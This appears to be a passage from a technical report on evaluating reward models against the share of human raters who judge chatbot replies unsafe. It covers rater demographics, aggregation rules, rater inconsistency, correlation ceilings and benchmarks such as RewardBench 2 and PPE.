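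Combining traits also added little predictive power overall. The models explained about 60% of the variation in verdicts with or without interactions between race and other traits. A model that used only each rater's strictness and each conversation's severity, with no demographic information, explained 59%.

The repeat study by Aroyo and colleagues compared countries more directly. They recruited 96 raters from two rating platforms, with people from India and the United States on each, and repeated the experiment four months later. They measured how far apart any two raters' answers were on the same conversation. The average distance was 0.064 between Indian raters and 0.030 between American raters, so the Indian raters disagreed among themselves about twice as much.

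Men also disagreed with one another more than women did (0.060 against 0.037), but a few individuals, rather than gender, could account for much of the gap. The highest figure, 0.123, came from Indian men on one platform, where only 12 Indian raters took part, men and women combined. American men and women were almost equally consistent (0.031 and 0.029).

Nineteen people took part in both rounds, and 11 of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, one of them 3,199 times. (Homan and colleagues put the overlap at 13, but DICES-990 has 173 raters, which is 96 + 96 − 19.) Each conversation came with 25 questions, so ten reversals may be trivial, but thousands suggest that some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individual raters contradicting themselves.

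DIVE provides similar evidence for images. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters gave an average harm score of 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while women gave 1.08 and men 0.85. These differences are small. If one Black and one White rater score an image, the Black rater has a 57% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance is 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with Generation X and older.

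The gaps narrowed when raters said how harmful *other people* would find the image, with the 57% falling to 53% and the 55% to 52%. Raters were then partly predicting a common opinion instead of giving their own, so a study meant to measure a population's judgement should ask raters for their own views.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how the make-up of a small panel affects its verdicts. They drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, compared the average scores, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups would each flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining raters would usually pass. Most verdicts would stay the same, but the changes are concentrated among the images a minority has the most reason to object to.

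Country-level values have effects of similar size. Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places them on two scales derived from an international survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics.

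But most differences between raters remained unexplained. Accounting for demographics reduced the variation in strictness between raters by about 5% on average, and accounting for cultural zones alone reduced it by about the same amount. For DICES-990, the reductions were 7.4% and 7.6%.

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that a majority would probably call unsafe in only one of the cultural map's four quarters. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items met this test. In DICES-990, 130 of 990 conversations did, and in 107 of these the objection came from the traditional, survival-oriented quarter that includes India. An American pool would probably have passed all 107. The 10% figure is uncertain, though, because a quarter needed only three ratings to be counted, and the rate fell to about 3% when the researchers required a probability above 70% instead of 50%.

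Language models are not yet a dependable substitute for missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four fairly small models could predict the verdicts of the cultural quarters. On the one dataset that covered all four quarters, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answers "unsafe". Stronger models might do better, but checking this would still require ratings from the missing group.

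### Public raters and experts

Expert labels would be a poor estimate of the share of public raters in DICES-350 who judge a conversation unsafe, although a few trained people cost less than a large pool and know the safety policy. In that dataset, a trust and safety expert labelled every conversation and five others checked the label. The final label differed from the public raters' majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the public majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round.

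Experts aren't always stricter than other raters. Rastogi and colleagues compared their diverse pool of raters for the DIVE images with policy raters, who were trained in safety guidelines. For 24% of the images, a majority of the policy raters judged the image unsafe. In the bias category, the policy raters often rated images safe that the diverse raters found harmful.

This result arose partly because the researchers favoured images on which the policy raters were split or disagreed with the person who had submitted the image as unsafe. Images that everyone had judged unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but only 5.5% of DIVE, so the experts' misses would probably be rarer in an ordinary sample. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of training from that of background.

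Experts may also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. The responses came from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists used the same rubric, with eight factors covering safety and quality.

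The psychiatrists agreed very little. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

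Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, since each described a coherent approach to treatment in interviews. One put immediate safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A response that tells someone to call a crisis line at once could look responsible under the first approach and dismissive under the second.

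Ratings from three psychiatrists can show that experts disagree, but not how the profession is divided. Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger pool wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They are right if the aim is a single correct rating, but estimating the share of psychiatrists who would call a response unsafe requires more psychiatrists.

Whether to use experts depends on the target population and the kind of danger. If a response recommends a lethal dose of a medicine, the share of the public who judge it unsafe partly measures how many people recognise the danger, so a pharmacist's judgement is more reliable. But a safety expert's judgement of whether a joke demeans people is only one opinion among many.

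### Groups and individuals

Demographic quotas are expensive, and the evidence that most differences lie within groups is a serious argument against relying on quotas. Homan and colleagues' estimates imply large individual differences. If a typical rater has a 33% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, then among people of the same race, gender, age and education, someone one standard deviation stricter than average would have a chance of about 64%, and someone one standard deviation more lenient about 11%. Hardly any of the differences between groups are that large. Because people within a group vary this much, one Black woman from Generation Z can't represent all the others.

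Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' moral values or past rating behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did. Researchers could in principle sample by these traits, but they would have to question people at length before recruiting them. To weight the answers, they would also need reliable figures on how common each set of values is in the population, and few exist.

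Quotas can still be useful even though demographics only weakly predict individual verdicts, because estimating a population's unsafe share is a different task from predicting one person's verdict. In the reweighting example, group membership explains only about 7% of the variation in individual verdicts, yet the wrong mix of groups moves the share from 26% to 38%. A larger pool would average out individual differences but wouldn't correct the mix, so 1,000 raters in the same 60–40 mix would still give a raw share of about 38%.

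A few broad groups with many raters in each are better for estimating an overall share than dozens of narrow groups with one rater each. Narrow groups make more sense when the aim is to discover who disagrees, as in DIVE, because researchers can combine each group's ratings across many images. But a single rater can't show what share of a narrow group objects to a particular response.

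## Turning individual ratings into an unsafe share

Researchers need an aggregation rule to combine raters' answers into one value for each response. The wording of the question and the choice of rule can change that value as much as the choice of raters can.

### Sixteen answers, one verdict

Aroyo and colleagues derived each DICES-350 rater's verdict with an any-yes rule, which counts a reply as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. They didn't ask raters outright whether the reply was unsafe.

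Under the any-yes rule, we can see why each rater objected, so someone who doesn't think political controversy is a safety matter can leave out that question and recalculate the share. But the share also depends on the number of questions. Suppose a rater who sees nothing wrong has a 1% chance of answering "yes" by mistake on each question, and the mistakes are independent. With 16 questions, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15%. With the 24 safety questions in DICES-990, it is 21%. Real mistakes probably cluster among a few careless raters, which would make the effect smaller, but the unsafe shares in the two parts of DICES are still not directly comparable.

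Researchers also need a rule for "unsure" verdicts. The lynching-tree reply's unsafe share is 59% if they count the eight unsure raters as not objecting, 64% if they drop them, and 66% if they count them as objecting. Researchers should choose a rule before they see any reward scores, or they could pick the one that best matches the scores.

### Asking about the parts or the whole

A single overall question tends to give a lower share than the any-yes rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented policies: a dress code, school-meal rules, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each policy prohibited three features, and the researchers collected 2,000 images or texts for each policy. For every item, 20 people said which features were present, and the researchers counted each person who said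 "yes" to any feature as reporting a violation. Another 20 people read the policy and said whether the item broke it.

The any-yes method found more violations under all four rules. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the judgement was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference. People were apparently more willing to say that a feature was present than that somebody had broken a rule.

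The difference also varied from item to item. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, which are the closest of the four to chatbot replies. Because the difference varies, changing the question can change the order of responses as well as their levels. A reward model might then match the order from one questionnaire but not another.

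Smaller changes to a questionnaire can also affect the results. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compares five versions of a form for labelling tweets and finds that the percentage labelled hateful or offensive depended on the version. One possible reason is that people who consider both labels at once focus too much on the difference between them.

### Ten raters and five rules

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's joke about a religious festival. Six belong to group A and four to group B, which celebrates the festival. Each person answers a list of specific questions, then one overall question, and then rates severity from 0 (harmless) to 4 (completely harmful).

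| Rater | Group | "Yes" to any specific question | Unsafe overall | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No | No | 0 |
| 2 | A | No | No | 0 |
| 3 | A | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | A | Yes | No | 1 |
| 5 | A | Yes | No | 1 |
| 6 | A | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | B | No | No | 1 |
| 8 | B | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 9 | B | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 10 | B | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Five aggregation rules give five different answers:

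| Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Any-yes share | 60% |
| Share on the overall question | 40% |
| Majority vote on the overall question | Safe |
| Mean severity | 1.5 out of 4 |
| Highest group share on the overall question | 75% (group B) |

The overall question measures the unsafe share most directly, because it asks people for the judgement the share is meant to count. Raters 4 and 5 may have noticed a stereotype without thinking it made the joke unsafe, and the any-yes rule overrides that opinion. However, the overall question leaves each rater to decide what "unsafe" covers. The any-yes rule is more useful when every rater should consider the same list of harms, since people may not think of misinformation unless asked about it.

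Unlike a share, mean severity distinguishes mild unease from alarm. But you can't recover the share from the mean. The mean is 0.4 whether one rater in ten gives a 4 or four in ten give a 1, if the rest give 0.

The highest group share shows objections that the overall share hides. In the DIVE project's image ratings, the result would often depend on which group was chosen. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that, of the ethnic groups, Black raters most often gave scores of 2 or more to images in the bias category and scores of 3 or more to violent images. But taking the maximum favours small groups with unusual samples. If 30% of the people in every group would object and a study samples ten raters from each of twelve groups, the highest group share will average about 54%.

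Majority vote suits a decision with only two outcomes, such as whether to block a response. A few careless raters can't change the result unless the vote is close. But majority vote is by far the worst of the five as a measure of public opinion.

### What majority vote destroys

Majority vote gives responses with unsafe shares of 51% and 99% the same label, and responses with shares of 49% and 51% opposite labels.

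To calculate how much of the order this destroys, suppose every response has a different unsafe share and a fraction m of the responses have an unsafe share above one half. With a large number of responses, the rank correlation between the majority labels and the shares is √(3m(1 − m)), even if the labels contain no errors. That is 0.87 when half the responses are labelled "unsafe" and 0.52 when a tenth are. A model whose scores only reproduced these labels would have the same rank correlation with the shares.

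Majority labels also exaggerate some disagreements, such as those between experts and the public in DICES-350. If an expert calls a conversation unsafe and the public's majority label is "safe", that counts as a disagreement whether 45% of the public called it unsafe or nobody did.

The loss may affect training too. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses about gender-related topics, with about three raters per response. They trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using several aggregation rules. Keeping every individual rating reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, so having more training examples doesn't explain much of the gain. Training only on responses that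 all raters agreed on worked worst, but this rule left little data because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. The experiment used direct preference optimization without a reward model and measured the chatbots' toxicity, so it doesn't show which rule would make reward scores follow the unsafe share.

### Severity scales and responsiveness

Ali and colleagues also found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings, although the yes-or-no version left out neutral answers and so had less data. A scale records more than a yes or no, but people use scales differently, with some preferring the ends and others the middle. In Jafari and colleagues' study of psychiatrists, the most lenient psychiatrist gave a higher rating than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. Their average ratings differed by about half a point on a five-point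 scale, so a response's mean rating would depend on which of them rated it.

Examples can make a rating scale clearer. *PluriHarms* used a scale from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100. These examples defined the ends of the scale, but raters still had to decide for themselves where everything else belonged.

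Researchers also need a cut-off to turn severity ratings into an unsafe share. For the festival joke, 70% of raters gave a score of at least 1, 40% gave at least 2, and 30% gave at least 3. Whichever cut-off researchers choose, they assume that the same score means the same thing from different people.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures to test whether raters and groups use a scale to mark severity in the same way. The measures compare a rater's or group's scores with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. The reference comes either from trained raters who follow guidelines or from all the public raters except the person or group being tested.

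One of the measures, monotonic precision area, tests whether each step up the scale means something. Let P(s) be the proportion of items with score s that the reference labels unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 4, when the rater uses every score, the measure is

(1/6) × Σ_s Σ_{i<s} [P(s) − max_{j≤i} P(j)]

For every pair of scores, the measure takes the proportion at the higher score and subtracts the highest proportion found at or below the lower score. It then adds up these differences and divides by 6, the largest possible total, so the maximum is 1. Negative results count as zero. If the proportions at scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the result is 0.67. If they are 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%, it falls to 0.53, because scores 1, 2 and 3 all have the same proportion.

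The other measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. A rater can do well on this measure and still use the middle of the scale almost at random.

Mishra and colleagues found this kind of difference between groups in the DIVE ratings. For sexual images, with trained raters as the reference, the monotonic precision area was 0.34 for Latino raters and 0.45 for White raters, while the weighted recall areas were closer, at 0.62 and 0.64. The Latino raters separated safe from unsafe images almost as well as the White raters did, but their finer distinctions matched the trained raters' verdicts less closely.

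A low value doesn't show that a group is using the scale badly. Groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures when the reference came from the rest of the public, but not when it came from trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the public's collective judgement may miss how historically marginalised groups see severity. They warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

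Mean severity and a share based on a cut-off therefore both mix people's opinions with how they use the scale. Also asking the overall yes-or-no question would help separate opinions from scale use, because researchers could see the score at which members of each group start to call a response unsafe.

### Inconsistent raters

Some ratings may not express a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no real view. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found that one person had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

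They found similar instability in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated 150 prompts. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher judged them equivalent, but differences this large are hard to explain as considered opinions.

To measure each rater's inconsistency across the whole dataset, the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

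inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as among randomly chosen prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

Less consistent raters were more lenient: the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

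The effects look smaller in their appendix. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Seventeen of 150 is 11%, and the published figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The 13 points is the gap between the halves, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The simulation's filter also removes half the raters, far more than a few careless people.

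Ghafouri and colleagues see filtering mainly as a way to remove noise, which can distort an unsafe share. If a fifth of raters answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, a true share of 5% becomes 14% and a true share of 95% becomes 86%. Removing those raters would restore the correct shares. Inattention may not explain all the noise, because the researchers say inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

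But filtering by this ratio may also remove part of the population. PluriHarms includes prompts at different levels of harm by design, and people's ratings broadly follow those levels (a rank correlation of 0.59). If the themes contain similar mixtures of mild and severe prompts, a rater who judges every prompt by its severity, whatever its theme, will have a ratio close to 1. Another rater, who gives 90 to everything about child harm and 20 to everything about privacy, will have a ratio close to zero. The filter would keep the second rater and remove the first, even though the first pays more attention to the individual prompts.

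Since the less consistent raters are also more lenient, removing them would make the public look stricter than it is. Reweighting by demographics probably couldn't correct this, because age, education, political views and other recorded traits barely predicted how consistent a rater was.

The ratio is therefore a poor basis for excluding people, even though some of the ratings are clearly unreliable. Repeating questions is a better test because it can reveal inconsistent answers from both lenient and strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, but they say it is unknown whether filtering by such tests would improve a reward model. Repeated questions also can't distinguish carelessness from real ambivalence, and ambivalent people still belong to the population.

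Researchers can at least report the unsafe share with and without the raters they exclude. In DICES-350, if half of the 104 remaining raters call a reply unsafe, the share among all 123 recruits could be from 42% to 58%, depending on how the 19 excluded raters rated it.

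## Comparing reward scores with the unsafe share

Once researchers have a reliable unsafe share for each response in a set, comparing the shares with a reward model's scores takes little computing. Interpreting the resulting correlation is harder, because noise in the ratings can weaken it and features such as refusals can inflate it.

### Choosing the responses

The responses should cover the whole range of unsafe shares, from responses almost nobody judges unsafe to responses almost everyone does. If every share lies between 0% and 10%, many of the differences between responses come from which raters happened to take part, so even an excellent reward model's scores would correlate only weakly with the shares.

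Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations for DICES-350 so that earlier raters had labeled half of them "safe" and half "unsafe". In-house experts judged more than 40% of the conversations benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme. This mixture makes a correlation between reward scores and the unsafe share easier to detect. The same reward model would probably show a weaker correlation in everyday use, where most replies are harmless.

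DICES has two drawbacks for testing a reward model. Its replies come from LaMDA, a Google chatbot older than ChatGPT, and many are short and informal. Current reward models learned mostly from longer, more polished answers, so a weak correlation might only mean that the replies differ from the training data. More seriously, each conversation has just one rated reply, so researchers can't use DICES to check whether a reward model correctly orders several replies to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters most in training. PluriHarms and DIVE don't help either, because their raters judged prompts and images, not replies.

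A suitable collection might have 100 prompts with six replies each, written by current chatbots of varying caution, and 50 raters per reply. That is 30,000 ratings, fewer than DICES-350 contains. The same 50 people should rate all six replies to a prompt, but different prompts can have different raters. If each person rated the replies to ten prompts, the study would need 500 people. Raters who see all six replies to a prompt in a row may compare them instead of judging each by itself, so scattering the replies through the session would be better.

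### Scoring the responses

Each conversation must be in the format the reward model was trained on, including its markers for the start of each turn. The earlier turns form the prompt, and only the last reply is the response, because that is what the raters judged. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, includes an example from DICES-990. The chatbot asks whether the user is going to be okay, the user says yes, and after some friendly words the chatbot ends with "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." That line could be considerate or sulky, depending on the earlier turns. If the whole transcript were pasted in as one block, the format would be unfamiliar to the reward model, and the score would also cover sentences that nobody rated.

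The next step is to check whether higher scores mean safer or more harmful responses. A good result is usually a negative correlation between the score and the unsafe share, but some models trained on safety data give higher scores to more harmful responses. Scoring a few obvious cases, such as a friendly answer and a string of insults, shows which direction a model uses. This check has to come before calculating any correlation, because reversing the sign after an unwelcome result could hide a real failure.

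### Correlations within and across prompts

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the rank order of the values. If responses with unsafe shares of 5%, 30% and 59% score 4.0, 1.2 and 0.9, Spearman's correlation is −1 and Pearson's is −0.89. Reporting both helps show whether the scores rank the responses in the wrong order or only space them unevenly.

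Both correlations are worth computing twice, once across all responses and once within prompts. For the within-prompt Spearman correlation, researchers calculate the correlation for each prompt and average the results. With six responses per prompt and no real relationship, the standard error is about 0.45 for a single prompt but only 0.045 for the average over 100 prompts. For the within-prompt Pearson correlation, they subtract the prompt's average score and average unsafe share from each response's values, then correlate the differences.

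If the correlation were strong within prompts but weak across them, that would suggest the weakness comes from the constant that training leaves undetermined for each prompt. The model could still be good for training a chatbot. A weak correlation within prompts and a strong one across them would be more worrying, because it would mean the model had learned which topics attract objections but couldn't distinguish acceptable replies on those topics from unacceptable ones. DICES only allows the comparison across prompts, so it can't show which case applies.

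### The highest correlation possible

Even a perfect predictor of the population's judgement wouldn't reach a correlation of −1, because the observed shares come from a limited number of raters. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, measured this effect on DICES-350 to put language-model judges' scores in context (the best judge reached 0.61). They correlated each of 112 raters' verdicts with the share of all the raters who called each conversation unsafe. The median correlation was 0.51, and the middle half fell between 0.44 and 0.58. The average of three random raters reached 0.72. The shares from two random halves of the pool correlated with each other at 0.95 (95% interval 0.93 to 0.96).

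The second and third figures follow from the first. Let ρ be the single-rater reliability, which is the typical correlation between two raters' verdicts. It is roughly the square of one rater's correlation with the average of a large pool, so here ρ ≈ 0.51² ≈ 0.26. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

R_k is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k raters. Its square root is the expected correlation between the average of k raters and the average of an unlimited pool. For three raters, R_3 is 0.78/1.52, or 0.51, and its square root is 0.72. For 56 raters, which is half the pool, R_56 is 14.6/15.3, or 0.95. Both match what Movva and colleagues found.

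A perfect predictor would know the average of the unlimited pool, so the square root of R_k is also the ceiling on its correlation with the observed shares:

| Raters per response | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.95 |
| 112 | 0.99 |

With three raters per response, a reward model that matched the public perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.72, which could be mistaken for a substantial mismatch. With 112 raters, this ceiling is close enough to 1 to ignore. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the correlation with the true share. An observed correlation of size 0.30 becomes 0.42 if the shares came from three raters each, but stays at 0.30 if they came from 112.

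The ceilings in the table apply to conversations as varied as those in DICES-350, where the same people rated every conversation. The ceiling is lower if different raters judge each response or if the true shares vary little. With different raters for each response and true shares spread evenly between 0% and 20%, ρ is 0.04, and the ceiling is 0.32 with three raters and 0.90 with 112.

The median rater's correlation of 0.51 is a poor threshold for judging a reward model. A rater answers only yes or no, while a reward model's score can take any value, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. For this reason, Movva and colleagues also reduced their judges' 1-to-5 ratings to two values before comparing them with people. Splitting a bell-shaped set of scores at its midpoint lowers its correlation by about a fifth, so a reward model at 0.55 would drop to 0.44, around the bottom quarter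 of raters. The raters were also giving their own opinions, not predicting everyone else's, so a person with unusual views can have a low correlation without being a bad judge of safety.

### How certain the correlation is

If a reward model's scores have a correlation of size 0.30 with the unsafe shares of 350 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.39. The usual calculation converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.31 here, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.054 for 350 responses. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z of 0.204 to 0.415, which is then converted back to correlations. With 50 responses, the confidence interval would run from 0.02 to 0.53, and with 990, from 0.24 to 0.36.

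This formula leaves out the variation due to which raters took part. Resampling can account for chance in the selection of both conversations and raters. Researchers draw 350 conversations at random from the original 350, allowing repeats, and draw raters from the pool in the same way. They then recalculate the shares and the correlation, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the correlations forms the interval. If the data has several responses per prompt, researchers should draw prompts at random and keep each prompt's responses together.

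Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) use DICES-350 in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* to show that the way raters are drawn affects how significant a difference between models appears. They simulated two models, one that drew its verdicts from the human ratings and another that did the same but had 30% of its verdicts randomly altered. They then tested whether the difference in accuracy was larger than chance would explain. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.045 when they drew one set of raters for all conversations, but 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation. Separate draws ignore that a strict rater is strict in every conversation, so they make the result look more certain than it is.

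The same simulations support comparing shares rather than majority labels. With 20% of the verdicts altered, the average error in the shares showed a significant difference with 2,500 ratings, from 25 conversations with 100 raters each. Accuracy on majority labels never showed one, even with 50,000 ratings.

Resampling raters also adds noise. The noise is negligible with 112 raters, but with three per response it would lower the resampled correlations by more than a tenth, and the interval would need correcting.

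When two reward models score the same conversations, the intervals for their correlations can overlap even though one model is clearly better. Movva and colleagues therefore compute both correlations in each of 1,000 resamples and treat one model as better only if its correlation is higher in at least 95% of them.

They also test whether a model follows some groups' judgements more closely than others'. They shuffle the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and check whether the real group's correlation stands out from those of random groups of the same size. DICES-350 was too small for this. In the shuffled data, groups the size of the Latina one had correlations with GPT-4's ratings from 0.44 to 0.64, so the test could miss a substantial real difference.

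### Refusals, length and wording

Even a precise correlation may have little to do with how people judge safety. If a reward model simply favours refusals, and few people find refusals unsafe, its scores will follow the shares without telling one substantive answer from another. Researchers can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates what remains after removing the effect of a third variable z. With s for the score and q for the unsafe share:

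r_sq·z = (r_sq − r_sz × r_qz) / √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_qz²))

Suppose the reward score has a correlation of −0.45 with the unsafe share, and whether a response is a refusal has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and −0.6 with the share. After controlling for refusal, the partial correlation between score and share is −0.14, so most of the apparent agreement came from refusals.

The correlation between reward scores and the unsafe share may partly reflect reward models' tendency to favour refusals. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, reported on this tendency. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid the problem in one of its tests by using only pairs in which the preferred response was chosen for safety and not for answering the question. But refusing is also a way to be safe, so controlling for refusals discards part of what the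 model got right. It is best to report the correlation with and without the control, and to repeat it on the non-refusals alone.

Response length can hide a real relationship between reward scores and the unsafe share. Reward models often score longer answers higher, and longer answers also give raters more to object to. If length has a correlation of 0.4 with both the score and the share, an observed correlation of −0.10 between them becomes −0.31 after controlling for length.

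Other aspects of style are harder to reduce to a single number. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed prompts and responses in ten ways, such as adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms and translating the text. They tested whether these changes made 26 models, most of them ordinary reward models, less confident in the correct choice. On general chat questions, only four models showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the changes, and 22 became less confident after translation. The models were robust on mathematics and code but much less so on chat and safety. A researcher could paraphrase a sample of the rated replies and measure how much their scores change. If paraphrasing a reply changes its score about as much as scores differ between replies, wording accounts for a good part of the scores.

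The chatbot that wrote each reply also matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models score replies from eight chatbots to 977 prompts. Each reward model gave slightly higher scores to text from the language model it was built on, or from closely related models. In a test with several chatbots' replies to each prompt, this preference could be mistaken for a judgement about safety.

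### Testing level as well as order

To test whether a score can be used to estimate the unsafe share, researchers need a curve that converts one into the other. The curve can take any shape as long as the unsafe share never rises with the score. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve of this kind by averaging the unsafe shares of neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. If scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to unsafe shares of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%, the middle two shares are out of order, so the curve assigns 25% to both and leaves the others unchanged.

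Researchers fit the curve on some of the responses and check it on the rest, keeping all responses to the same prompt in the same group. Among held-out responses with a predicted unsafe share of about 25%, the average observed share should be about 25%. The observed shares for individual responses will differ more from their predictions, partly because of chance in the ratings.

Besides being well calibrated, the curve has to predict shares more accurately than guessing the average share for every reply. Random scores would produce an almost flat curve that makes nearly that same guess, and its predictions would still be right on average. If shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, always guessing the average gives a typical error of 20 points. A score with a correlation of size 0.30 reduces that error only to about 19 points, while a correlation of size 0.90 would reduce it to about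 9.

A developer who wants to block replies that more than a fifth of the public would find unsafe can test that rule on held-out replies, by counting how many with an unsafe share above 20% the curve would let through and how many with a share below 20% it would block. The results apply only to similar prompts and the same population. A curve fitted to provocative conversations may be badly wrong for medical questions, where scores may be higher or lower for reasons unrelated to safety.

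### What RewardBench 2 and PPE measure

Developers usually judge reward models by pairwise accuracy (how often the better response gets the higher score) or a similar measure. Two widely used benchmarks are RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced PPE in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Both benchmarks are still used, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), but neither measures whether scores follow the unsafe share.

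RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including 450 on safety. Each safety prompt comes with one refusal, which counts as correct, and three responses that comply. A reward model succeeds if it scores the refusal highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The benchmark marks refusal as correct but doesn't record what share of people would find the guide unsafe.

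Malik and colleagues deliberately left out contested cases. They removed categories such as subjective matters, used written criteria to label the responses, and checked every example by hand. These choices make the labels dependable, but they exclude the responses that would most divide a broad population. Recent chatbots refused so reliably that the researchers needed weaker models and special instructions to obtain bad responses. A reward model that had learned only to favour refusals could do very well on the safety set and still rank the complying responses in random order.

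The best reward models do very well on safety. In the mid-2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average, 84.1%, and scored 96.7% on safety. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that it ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. An older model from the same developer scored slightly higher on safety, 96.9%, but its overall average was only 75.3%.

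A reward model can reach such high accuracy even if its scores correlate only moderately with the unsafe share. If scores and shares both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of size 0.60, the model will correctly order about 97% of pairs whose shares differ by 3.5 standard deviations. Shares of 8% and 92% are that far apart when the standard deviation is 24 percentage points. The model will correctly order only about 70% of randomly chosen pairs, or 60% if the correlation is 0.30.

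PPE is closer to public opinion in that its preference set contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people, who voted on replies from 20 chatbots on the public site Chatbot Arena. But the voters chose the reply they preferred, for whatever reason, and each comparison has only one vote. The researchers also used an automatic filter to remove potentially harmful conversations, which are the most relevant to a study of safety. In the 2024 results, the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, excluding ties, and a combination of language-model judges agreed with 68.6%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the highest agreement possible, which can't be calculated from one vote per comparison.

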